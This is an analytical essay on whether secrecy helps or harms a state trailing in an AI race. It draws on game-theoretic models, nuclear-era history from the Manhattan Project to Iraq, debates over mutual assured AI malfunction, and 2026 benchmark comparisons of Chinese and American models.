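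Budgets are fixed, so a leader can race harder only by taking less care. It cannot build more data centers, the way the United States built more missiles, and neither state can drop out, attack or negotiate.

In the basic model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter. If both states' precautions count equally, each has less reason to take them, because some of the benefit goes to its rival. With *η* at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44 in a perfectly decisive race where neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. This version may fit AI better, since a carelessly built system could do damage whether or not its developer was ahead.

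### Germany and the Manhattan Project

The same paper applies the model to several historical races. Its examples were chosen to illustrate the argument, so they are not strong tests of it. Some of the history also needs correcting.

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. German officials had decided by the middle of 1942 that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and their scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. But the Allies did not know this, and by 1944 the project was costing 0.4% of American GDP. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

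Germany looks like the distant laggard whose secrecy makes the leader hurry in the worked example. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the Americans took risks with safety. The physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some of the scientists still worried until after the first test.

The American response to learning the truth about Germany's program fits the model less well. In November 1944, investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterward, but hardly anyone followed. The United States had already built its enormous factories and was still at war with Japan. To slow a leader down, reassurance about its rival probably has to come before the leader has spent most of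 the money.

Germany itself did not suffer from the American effort it had helped provoke, because it surrendered two months before the first test.

The project also offers some evidence about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and the American government greatly increased its spending. The paper attributes the increase to rising decisiveness. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, so enmity and military budgets were also rising.

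Secrecy also gave the Soviets a clue to the American bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing their work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Any AI laboratory that stops releasing its research faces the same problem, because sudden silence in a field where people normally publish can suggest strength.

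### Sputnik

Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, each superpower knew the other was planning a satellite, but the United States had underestimated Soviet progress and Eisenhower had given the American program little priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a race in which public knowledge that the two rivals were close made both go faster.

The Americans did hurry. In December 1957 a Vanguard rocket carrying a small satellite rose about a meter, fell back and exploded in front of television cameras. The first American satellite reached orbit on January 31, 1958, on an Army rocket that the administration had rejected in favor of Vanguard. From 1964 to 1966 the United States spent more than 4% of its federal budget on NASA.

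The Soviet Union had a real lead in satellites but was much poorer than the United States. Showing that lead brought it several years of prestige, but then prompted the United States to compete, with more money to spend. Many people compared DeepSeek's release of a strong model in January 2025 to Sputnik.

Sputnik is only partly an example of public knowledge, however. Everyone could see the satellite, but much of the American alarm was about Soviet missiles, which outsiders could not count. A country that shows one impressive capability and hides the rest may frighten its rival more than it would by showing everything or nothing.

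### South Africa's hidden bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as evidence that a state which is close behind can avoid a race by hiding. South Africa built six simple fission bombs, of the same general type as the Hiroshima bomb. The paper mistakenly calls them thermonuclear weapons, saying that the first was assembled in 1979 and five more by 1990. Thermonuclear weapons are far more powerful and much harder to make, and South Africa never had one.

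South Africa's nuclear program was only partly hidden. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari. The Soviet Union told the United States, and South Africa called off the test under pressure from both superpowers and several other governments. It then built its bombs more quietly, dismantled them around 1990 and admitted to them in 1993. American suspicions had already led to an embargo on nuclear fuel, but firm proof would probably have brought harsher penalties.

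Secrecy therefore seems to have protected South Africa from punishment. The case that it also prevented a race is weaker, because South Africa was far behind the superpowers in nuclear strength and none of its neighbors had a bomb program to speed up. If the country came under serious attack, its leaders planned to tell Western governments about the bombs in the hope of forcing them to help.

Argentina and Brazil were much closer to each other in nuclear technology, and each had been suspicious of the other's work. They opened their facilities to each other and set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. This openness calmed them, although it should make close rivals race harder if enmity is high. Low enmity could explain the result, since both countries had recently replaced military governments with civilian ones and their relations had improved.

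### Restraint when some progress is hidden

States can adjust their level of caution during a race by slowing down, seeing what their rival does and speeding up again. Secrecy can therefore also do harm by making it harder to notice that a rival has broken a truce.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* below one. Disaster is possible whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

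If the companies can see each other's work, their behavior depends on the yearly rate of disaster while they race. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they cannot sustain restraint, because the profits from racing are worth the risk. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, the danger is great enough that a company would sometimes slow down even if its rival kept racing. Between these two rates, either racing or restraint can last.

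Suppose new work stays hidden for a time *L* before release. A company that breaks the truce can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. In the middle range, the truce lasts only if *L* is short enough.

A made-up example shows how much the delay can matter. Let *α* be 1 a year, *β* 0.5 and *g* 0.5, and suppose the companies discount future profits at 60% a year. The middle range then covers disaster rates from 25% to 50% a year. Restraint is possible at 30% if hidden work becomes known within about seven months, and at 40% even if that takes more than two years. AI companies now keep new models internal for weeks or months, which would be short enough in both cases. If a government kept its best systems hidden for a year, restraint would be impossible at the 30% rate.

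A trailing state could lose a lot if the leader cannot see its progress. In the version without hidden work, the leading company can show restraint by waiting while the one behind develops at full speed and catches up. The leader waits only if its own development is not already too far ahead of safety research, and it expects its rival to slow down once they are level. It is hard to see why a leader would wait for a rival whose progress it could not follow.

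The model probably understates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that hidden systems earn nothing and endanger nobody until they are released. A real unreleased AI system can speed up research, and someone could steal it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops cannot restart, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, both companies may keep going until a disaster occurs, because a company that stops cannot count on its rival to respond quickly. If the average delay is short, they stop at most a little later than they would with perfect information.

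In one example, if the unit of time is a year, the average delay has to exceed 15 years before endless racing can sustain itself. Secrecy may be less harmless than this suggests, because the example assumes a disaster rate of 100% a year, which gives both companies an unusually strong reason to stop. If the danger were smaller, a shorter delay would be enough to sustain endless racing.

More openness does not always help if the companies distrust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. With the same numbers, both can still stop at once if each would take two years on average to notice that the other had stopped. If noticing takes 15 months, they can't, because each would rather keep going and wait for proof. If it takes less than about ten months, restraint is possible again, because a company that stops first can expect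 a rational rival to follow soon. A trailing state that opens up slightly may therefore get no restraint in return, even if opening up much more would have worked.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online to play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

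The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, did choose Unsafe more often. The players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

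The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if its rival had done so in the previous round, though a separate preplanned analysis found a weaker effect that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and not significant at all when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and its rival Safe, being further behind slightly lowered those odds. In a simpler analysis that averaged over all these situations, players who were ahead seemed a little more likely to choose Unsafe.

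Players could see their rival's choices and progress throughout, so the experiment does not test secrecy. If imitation matters as much as it seems to, secrecy could help a trailing state that is cutting corners, because the leader would not see this and copy it. It could also hurt a careful trailing state by hiding its caution from the leader. The experiment differs from a real AI race in other ways too. Each player's risks threatened only that player, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides, and online volunteers may not behave much like governments.

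### When news of progress speeds up or discourages a rival

A laboratory may unintentionally reveal its progress when it publishes a safety warning. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its own AI. If it publishes proof, other people can prepare their defenses. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced systems, so a rival will suspect that the laboratory is ahead and may speed up its own research.

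Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most when a warning sets off a chase, so they stay silent more often. A rival that understands this will read less into a warning but may still respond. Over a range of cases, doubling the reward for publishing a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one sets off a chase, so there are four times as many chases. Warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory publishes them only to prevent one. A large outside reward can remove that guarantee by leading laboratories to publish warnings that add more risk through racing than they prevent.

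The paper's main example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its own cybersecurity program, but the public record does not show that the announcement was the reason. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, is a better example of a rival responding to news. OpenAI says it started a targeted effort within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

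A trailing state that warned about its own AI might likewise convince the leader that it was catching up. It could avoid this by using a confidential channel to warn the people who need to fix the problem. Ding finds that adding such a channel can sharply reduce the number of chases per public warning.

News of a rival's progress can also have the opposite effect if the lead looks too large to overcome. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can either try to make a product with an old method or first do research to find a faster one. Suppose the old method takes five years on average, the research takes two and a half, and the new method then takes one. Research is the quicker route as long as neither firm has finished it.

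Once a firm learns that its rival has the new method, its best choice changes from research to the old method. Continuing its research gives it about a 14% chance of finishing the product first, because the rival will probably be done within a year or so, while switching gives it a 17% chance. A firm that cannot see its rival's progress does not know when to switch, so it may keep doing research when switching would be better.

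A firm with a breakthrough may therefore want to reveal it to discourage its competitor. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, finds that this helps the firm only if research is costly and the rival has not already revealed a breakthrough of its own. Kim and Poggi find that firms hide their discoveries if the prize for winning is large enough and the law strongly protects inventions kept secret. Governments competing over military AI also compete for large prizes, and they have no patent office to reward them for publishing.

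A visible American lead could in principle persuade China to stop trying to build the most capable models and concentrate on using the ones it has. China's interest in practical applications may have other causes. But if China did stop trying to catch up, it would want the United States to know, because American companies and officials might otherwise keep cutting corners to beat a competitor that was no longer trying to overtake them.

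## Whether secrecy invites or prevents a preventive attack

A leader worried about a rival's progress can work faster, or it can try to stop the rival by force. If it weighs only expected gains and losses, a preventive attack makes sense when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Here *q* is the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival's program is dangerous, and *s* is the chance that an attack would stop it. *L* is the loss that stopping the program would prevent. *C* is the harm that attacking would bring, including retaliation, foreign anger and the risk of a wider war.

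Hiding a program usually lowers *s*, because an attacker can miss the parts it hasn't found. The effect on *q* depends on what the leader would otherwise have seen. The table uses made-up numbers, with *L* at 100 and *C* at 30.

| What the leader sees | *q* | *s* | *q* × *s* × *L* | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious weakness | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | No |
| A suspicious program, partly hidden | 0.5 | 0.7 | 35 | Yes |
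| A suspicious program, well hidden | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | No |
| Obvious strength | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81 | Yes |

A state with a weak program is safest here if the leader can see how weak it is. If it hides the program badly, it no longer looks harmless and is still fairly easy to hit. Hiding it well makes an attack unattractive again, but only while the leader thinks the chance of danger is below 75%. A state with a strong program has to hide it well. If *s* falls below 0.3, even a leader certain of the danger would not attack.

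The leader can also choose a less costly attack. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if trying is costly. Suppose a cyberattack would only delay the program, so that *L* is 20, and would cost the leader 2. Against the obviously weak state, the expected gain is 1.8, slightly less than the cost. Against the suspicious, well-hidden program, it is 4. The same secrecy that prevents a bombing raid could therefore invite hacking, unless the leader fears that the hidden program could be used to hack back.

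### Attacks without proof

A trailing state also has some control over *q*, because it decides whether to build anything dangerous. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models this decision. If the leader can see every military investment, the threat of attack stops the trailing state from making a large one, and there is no war. If the trailing state can invest unseen, it may try to finish a weapon before the leader finds out. The leader knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of such an investment.

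A simplified example shows how this can hurt the state that has the secrets. Suppose the state loses 6 if it arms secretly. It then gains 25 from its weapons if the leader leaves it alone and nothing if the leader attacks. It also loses 40 if the leader attacks, whether or not it has armed. The leader loses 60 if the state gets its weapons, and can prevent this for certain by fighting a war in which the leader loses 30. The leader notices secret arming one time in five.

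If the leader never attacked without evidence of arming, arming would be worth the risk for the state, but if the state always armed, the leader would always attack. So both have to be unpredictable. The state arms about 56% of the time, and the leader attacks half the time when it has seen no evidence of arming. Four in ten of the leader's attacks hit a state that has not armed.

In this example, the trailing state would be better off if it were slightly worse at keeping secrets. It loses 20 on average when the leader notices secret arming 20% of the time. If the leader noticed it 30% of the time, the state would not arm, the leader would have no reason to attack, and the state would lose nothing.

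The leader attacks unarmed states by mistake more often when war does it less harm. If war lowered the leader's payoff by 20 instead of 30, the other state would arm only 38% of the time, but 57% of the attacks would hit an unarmed state. Debs and Monteiro also find in their own model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely the leader is to fight one against a state that isn't arming.

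The argument works only if the threat of attack can stop the investment. That is plausible for a small state's nuclear program but much less so for Chinese AI, which is also useful in peacetime. More openness would still correct a leading country's overestimate of China, but it would not make China stop investing.

Debs and Monteiro study doubt about what a rival is doing now. A leader can also be unsure how much the rival's program will matter later, and this kind of doubt may make an attack less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a reply to the wider literature on shifting power, models states that have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. It still finds some wars, but fewer than in models where states know the future shifts in advance. In the attack rule, this doubt affects *L*. If a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose 100 from a rival's AI and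 a 90% chance that it would lose 5, the expected loss is 14.5. If a war would mean a loss of 30, it is then not worth fighting, even if success is certain.

### Waiting until a program is nearly finished

A leader can wait before attacking a rival's program. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state that is developing nuclear weapons and another that sees its progress imperfectly. The second state waits to attack until the weapons seem imminent.

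Waiting is attractive because many programs fail without being attacked. Suppose the leader would lose 30 by fighting a war and 100 if the rival finished first, and the rival's program has a 10% chance of collapsing each year. Waiting a year reduces the leader's expected loss from war by 3, but if the rival finishes in that year, the leader loses 70 more than it would have by attacking. Waiting therefore makes sense until the chance that the rival will finish within the year passes about 4%.

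The evidence supports this. According to *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of their article, Bas and Coe examined 219 peacetime cases. The chance of a preventive attack was about 6% when intelligence estimates put the nuclear program's success less than four years away, and 1.9% when they put it further off. Governments were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the estimate was under four years.

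These figures are based on few attacks, and policy may have influenced the estimates, because officials who already want a war have reason to favor the most alarming date. Even so, an estimate of under four years led to an attack only about one time in 17.

If Bas and Coe are right, a trailing state that is years from success should want the leader to know it. Better intelligence makes the leader more patient with a slow program, which may even help the program succeed. Secrecy helps the trailing state only when it is close to success. A state could be open early and secretive later, but the change would warn the leader, just as the silence of American physicists warned Flyorov in 1942.

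Secrecy also makes it harder for the leader to time a preventive attack. The leader may be surprised by a rival's finished weapon, or go to war against a program that was making no progress. The Soviet, Chinese and Iraqi weapons programs show the consequences of such errors.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and an American aircraft detected the fallout a few days later. On September 20, before the news had reached everyone in the intelligence agencies, the CIA issued an estimate that the Soviets could have a bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The test had taken place almost a year before the CIA's earliest date and almost four years before its most probable one.

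Some Americans had considered preventing this by force. General Groves wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally before those plants became a threat. But as long as the bomb seemed years away, nobody had to decide whether to attack. In Bas and Coe's model, this outcome would count as a success for secrecy, because the program finished before the leader thought it was close.

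Better intelligence probably would not have led to an attack. The Americans had few bombs, did not know where all the Soviet plants were, and expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe if war came. In May 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon concluded that the existing plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. *C* was therefore very high and *s* was low, regardless of what American officials believed about the date.

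Events after the test also suggest this. Everyone now knew that the Soviet Union had a bomb but hardly any stockpile, which should have made a preventive attack tempting. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for telling a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. President Truman's advisers considered preventive war that year and rejected it.

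### American plans to attack China's program

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program much more seriously. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, recalled Kennedy wondering aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks, asked Moscow to join in, and discussed a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

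China hid the details of its bomb program, but not the fact that it wanted a bomb. It held no public ceremonies to open plants, gave its facilities code names or dull titles, such as Plant 404, and put the most important sites deep in the interior, where American spy planes had trouble reaching them. In December 1960 the CIA called its evidence fragmentary and guessed that China would test a bomb in 1963. Air Force intelligence thought the test might come in late 1961. China tested its bomb on October 16, 1964, so secrecy had led American analysts to think the program was closer to completion than it was, which is a dangerous mistake in Bas and Coe's model.

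American analysts also misunderstood how China was making the bomb. Other nuclear powers had used plutonium first, because a bomb needs less of it than of enriched uranium, and the analysts assumed that China would do the same. They mistook a uranium-processing plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. In 1962 the CIA still had not worked out that the plant at Lanzhou was for enriching uranium. When fallout from the test turned out to contain uranium-235, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote in his diary that it had come as a surprise.

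If Kennedy had sent an anonymous airplane to bomb Baotou in 1963, the attack would have damaged China's nuclear program but might have left the enrichment plant intact. U.S. officials did not know that they were wrong about plutonium, but some suspected that they were missing something. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, warned in a June 1964 paper that the United States could not be sure an attack would eliminate China's capability, and that China could rebuild. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001) summarizes Johnson's paper and others like it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had said in April 1963 that there was "no guarantee" that even open military force would make China accept a ban on tests.

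Johnson's more important argument was about *L*. He thought a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China and China could do nothing comparable in return. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his conclusion that "present policies require no change". According to a National Security Archive posting, a study he worked on in October 1963 described the bomb's direct military value to China as deterring attacks on its territory. China would therefore have little reason to use the bomb unless it was attacked first.

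The title in The Diplomat gives Johnson a lot of credit, but other things also held the Americans back. Khrushchev had refused to help, and Soviet diplomats were no more interested in 1964. Johnson was running for election as the candidate who would keep the country out of a bigger war. On September 15, 1964, his advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, but they were still willing to explore one with the Soviet Union. After the test, senior officials considered an attack only if China first committed some major aggression.

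China's secrecy probably helped a little by making a raid look less certain to work, but its visible weakness helped more. Even without access to the nuclear plant at Lanzhou, Johnson could see that China was poor, had few ways of delivering a bomb, and would suffer far more than the United States in a nuclear war. If China had persuaded him that it was strong, he would have had a weaker case for leaving it alone.

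### Iraq

Iraq tried both openness and secrecy with its nuclear program and was attacked both times. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad whose location was well known and which international inspectors visited. Iraq then put much more effort into enriching uranium in secret. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included only two nuclear sites. UN inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993).

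Iraq's secrecy was useful even though it did not prevent the 1991 war, which the coalition fought over Kuwait. Most of the nuclear program survived the bombing because it was hidden. Inspectors then dismantled what remained, because Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in.

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its forbidden weapons. It did this without inspectors and kept few records, which let it hide how much it had owned but later left it with no good way to show that the weapons were gone. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq quickly admitted to a larger biological weapons program than it had acknowledged and handed over a huge collection of documents. The inspectors now had far more information, but they trusted Iraq much less because they could see how thoroughly it had lied for four years.

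In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes the dilemma of a government that has cheated. It can admit everything, which confirms that it lied and may bring more punishment, or admit only part, which leaves gaps that look like more cheating. Iraq's leaders disagreed about how much to reveal, and lower officials did not always carry out orders to cooperate. Braut-Hegghammer doubts the common view that Saddam deliberately kept others guessing about his weapons to frighten Iran.

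A partial confession achieves little because a state that is still hiding weapons might also make one to look cooperative. Suppose outsiders think there is a 60% chance that a state is still hiding weapons. Suppose also that a state with nothing left to hide would hand over documents 90% of the time, and a state still hiding weapons would do so 70% of the time. After seeing the documents, outsiders should lower their estimate only to 54%.

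This was not nearly enough for Iraq in 2003. The United States planned to overthrow Iraq's government, which would end any weapons program whether or not anyone knew where it was, so hiding did not lower *s*. American officials also expected a quick and fairly cheap war. If *s* is 1, *L* is 100 and *C* is 10, the leader attacks if it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 ran to about 12,000 pages, much of it old material. On March 7, 2003, international inspectors reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. American troops were already in place, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

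Some American officials wanted to remove Saddam for reasons other than weapons, and no disclosure would have satisfied them, so Iraq is a weaker example of a war caused by secrecy than it first appears. Still, Iraq's suspected weapons were the main public argument for the war, and winning support would have been harder without that argument.

The Soviet Union and China kept secrets and escaped attack, but the United States had strong reasons not to attack either that had little to do with secrecy. The Soviet army could reach the English Channel, and China's bomb did not seem like much of a threat. Iraq had neither protection. Secrecy saved its factories in 1991, when it was already losing the war, but later helped its enemies argue for overthrowing its government.

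### Would anyone attack an AI program?

Mueller lists many ways to attack an AI program, from missile strikes and cyberattacks to assassinations and sabotage too subtle for the victim to notice. The targets include data centers, chip factories, power plants, researchers and the models themselves. This variety limits what a trailing state gains from secrecy, because an attacker can choose whichever target the state has failed to protect. The state might disguise a data center, but a factory for advanced chips is harder to hide because it is enormous and depends on a small number of suppliers.

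In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study from RAND, where Mueller works, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios in which the race for AGI might lead to war. They judge war unlikely in all three, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one.

RAND later published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four main variables: the shift in power the state expects, how well different attacks would work, what the attacker would lose by them, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The danger of a preventive attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change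 to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

The finding about monopolies means that the dangerous time for a trailing state may come after the leader has won, when the trailing state is about to catch up and the leader can use its new abilities to stop it. A state that was close to catching up would want to hide its progress. But a leader that already had AGI would probably be better at finding hidden data centers and breaking into them, so *s* would rise just when the trailing state most needed it to be low.

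James Fearon, in another chapter of the Kreps volume, argues that even a country with AGI could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed one, or force it to give up anything really important. If he is right, *L* is smaller than many people fear. The United States could tolerate a China that had AGI, and has less reason to take extreme measures to prevent it. Mueller agrees that an AI-enabled first strike may be a fantasy but warns that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. A government convinced that its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might attack even if the rival could not do so.

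China's nuclear weapons make *C* too high for an open attack, so the leading country's suspicions about Chinese AI mainly affect whether it attempts covert sabotage, which China might not be able to trace.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that this kind of sabotage could keep the peace. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone, first with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those fail, with physical attacks on its data centers. In their view, each side holds back because it knows this. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

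Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the country racing and China as the saboteur. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (Delaney gives this about 70%). The second is that China would then be willing to carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%). The third is that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the threat will slow the race.

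MAIM could suit a trailing state because it gives that state a veto over the leader. But the veto works only if the trailing state can see when the leader is getting close. Delaney expects China to be able to see this, because American companies probably can't keep its spies out. He even suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want American laboratories to adopt the highest level of security. If China could see inside the laboratories, it would be less likely to panic, and it could use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

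Under MAIM, a trailing state may have to give up some secrecy to benefit from its threats. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself. China would do better to offer to slow down too. The United States would want to check that China was doing so, and if China allowed no checks, the United States would have to take a very large promise on trust.

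Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied for RAND within days of the proposal, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr has since restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The objections are that neither country could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that AI capabilities improve gradually, so there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

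Delaney answers the last objection by arguing that threats can work without a clear threshold. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. Sabotage can also start small and escalate, which gives the other side a chance to learn where the limits are.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern different dangers. An unclear threshold may be enough to discourage a reckless move, but it does nothing to prevent a mistaken attack on a country that was not making one. Suppose a state watches its rival for ten years and has a 3% chance each year of a false alarm bad enough to make it attack. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is 26%. If the rival becomes more secretive and the yearly chance doubles to 6%, the ten-year chance rises to 46%. That might be tolerable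 if every attack were a minor hack that the victim could repair in a week, but not if the attacks were missile strikes. The case for MAIM is therefore much better for the mildest attacks it envisions than for the most severe.

In her chapter, Sarah Kreps says the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when countries can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster, more open race might be safer than a long, secretive one. Openness would help with false alarms, but speed might not, since it leaves less time to find out whether an alarm is real.

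### Making attacks pointless

RAND's work in 2026 emphasizes surviving an attack more than threatening one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against whatever an AI-equipped adversary might do. If a country can absorb an attack and carry on, its rival has less to gain by attacking, and the country has less reason to panic about its rival's progress.

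Mazarr's version combines resilience with a formal promise by each side not to attack the other's AI, heavy investment to avoid falling far behind, and the best possible intelligence about the other side's programs. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance.

Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them, but also wants to know as much as possible about the rival's. These aims conflict, because if both countries hide their facilities, neither can learn much about the other's. Spare capacity, hardened buildings and good network security avoid this conflict because they lower *s* without raising *q*. They cost more than secrecy, which is a problem for a country short of chips, but a trailing state that could afford them would have less need to hide.

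Root (2026), at RAND, does not expect restraint to come easily. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest one, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival regardless of what the rival does, so both choose sabotage. The possibility of sudden "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes this worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

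*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. This is hard if a rival is certain that the United States is about to gain overwhelming power, because the United States might not keep a promise of restraint once it had nothing to fear. But a rival might think there is only an even chance that AI can provide such power, an even chance that the United States will get it first, and an even chance that it would then use that power to destroy its rivals. The rival would then see a one in eight chance of being destroyed, and modest reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking.

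The same reasoning applies to a trailing state that wants to reassure the leader. China can encourage doubt about whether AI can decide a contest between great powers without revealing where its data centers are or how it trains its models. Its focus on practical applications may already help, at least with Americans who believe this focus is sincere.

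## What the United States can see of Chinese AI in 2026

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October 2026 article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the best Chinese models about 3% behind the best American ones, the smallest gap on record. Seven weeks later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. An American official can find a figure to support almost any policy, even though anyone can download and test many of the leading Chinese models.

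### From test scores to months

The US government tests Chinese models itself through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In April, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined until then. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers. The table shows the percentage scores of V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

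| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 |
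| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

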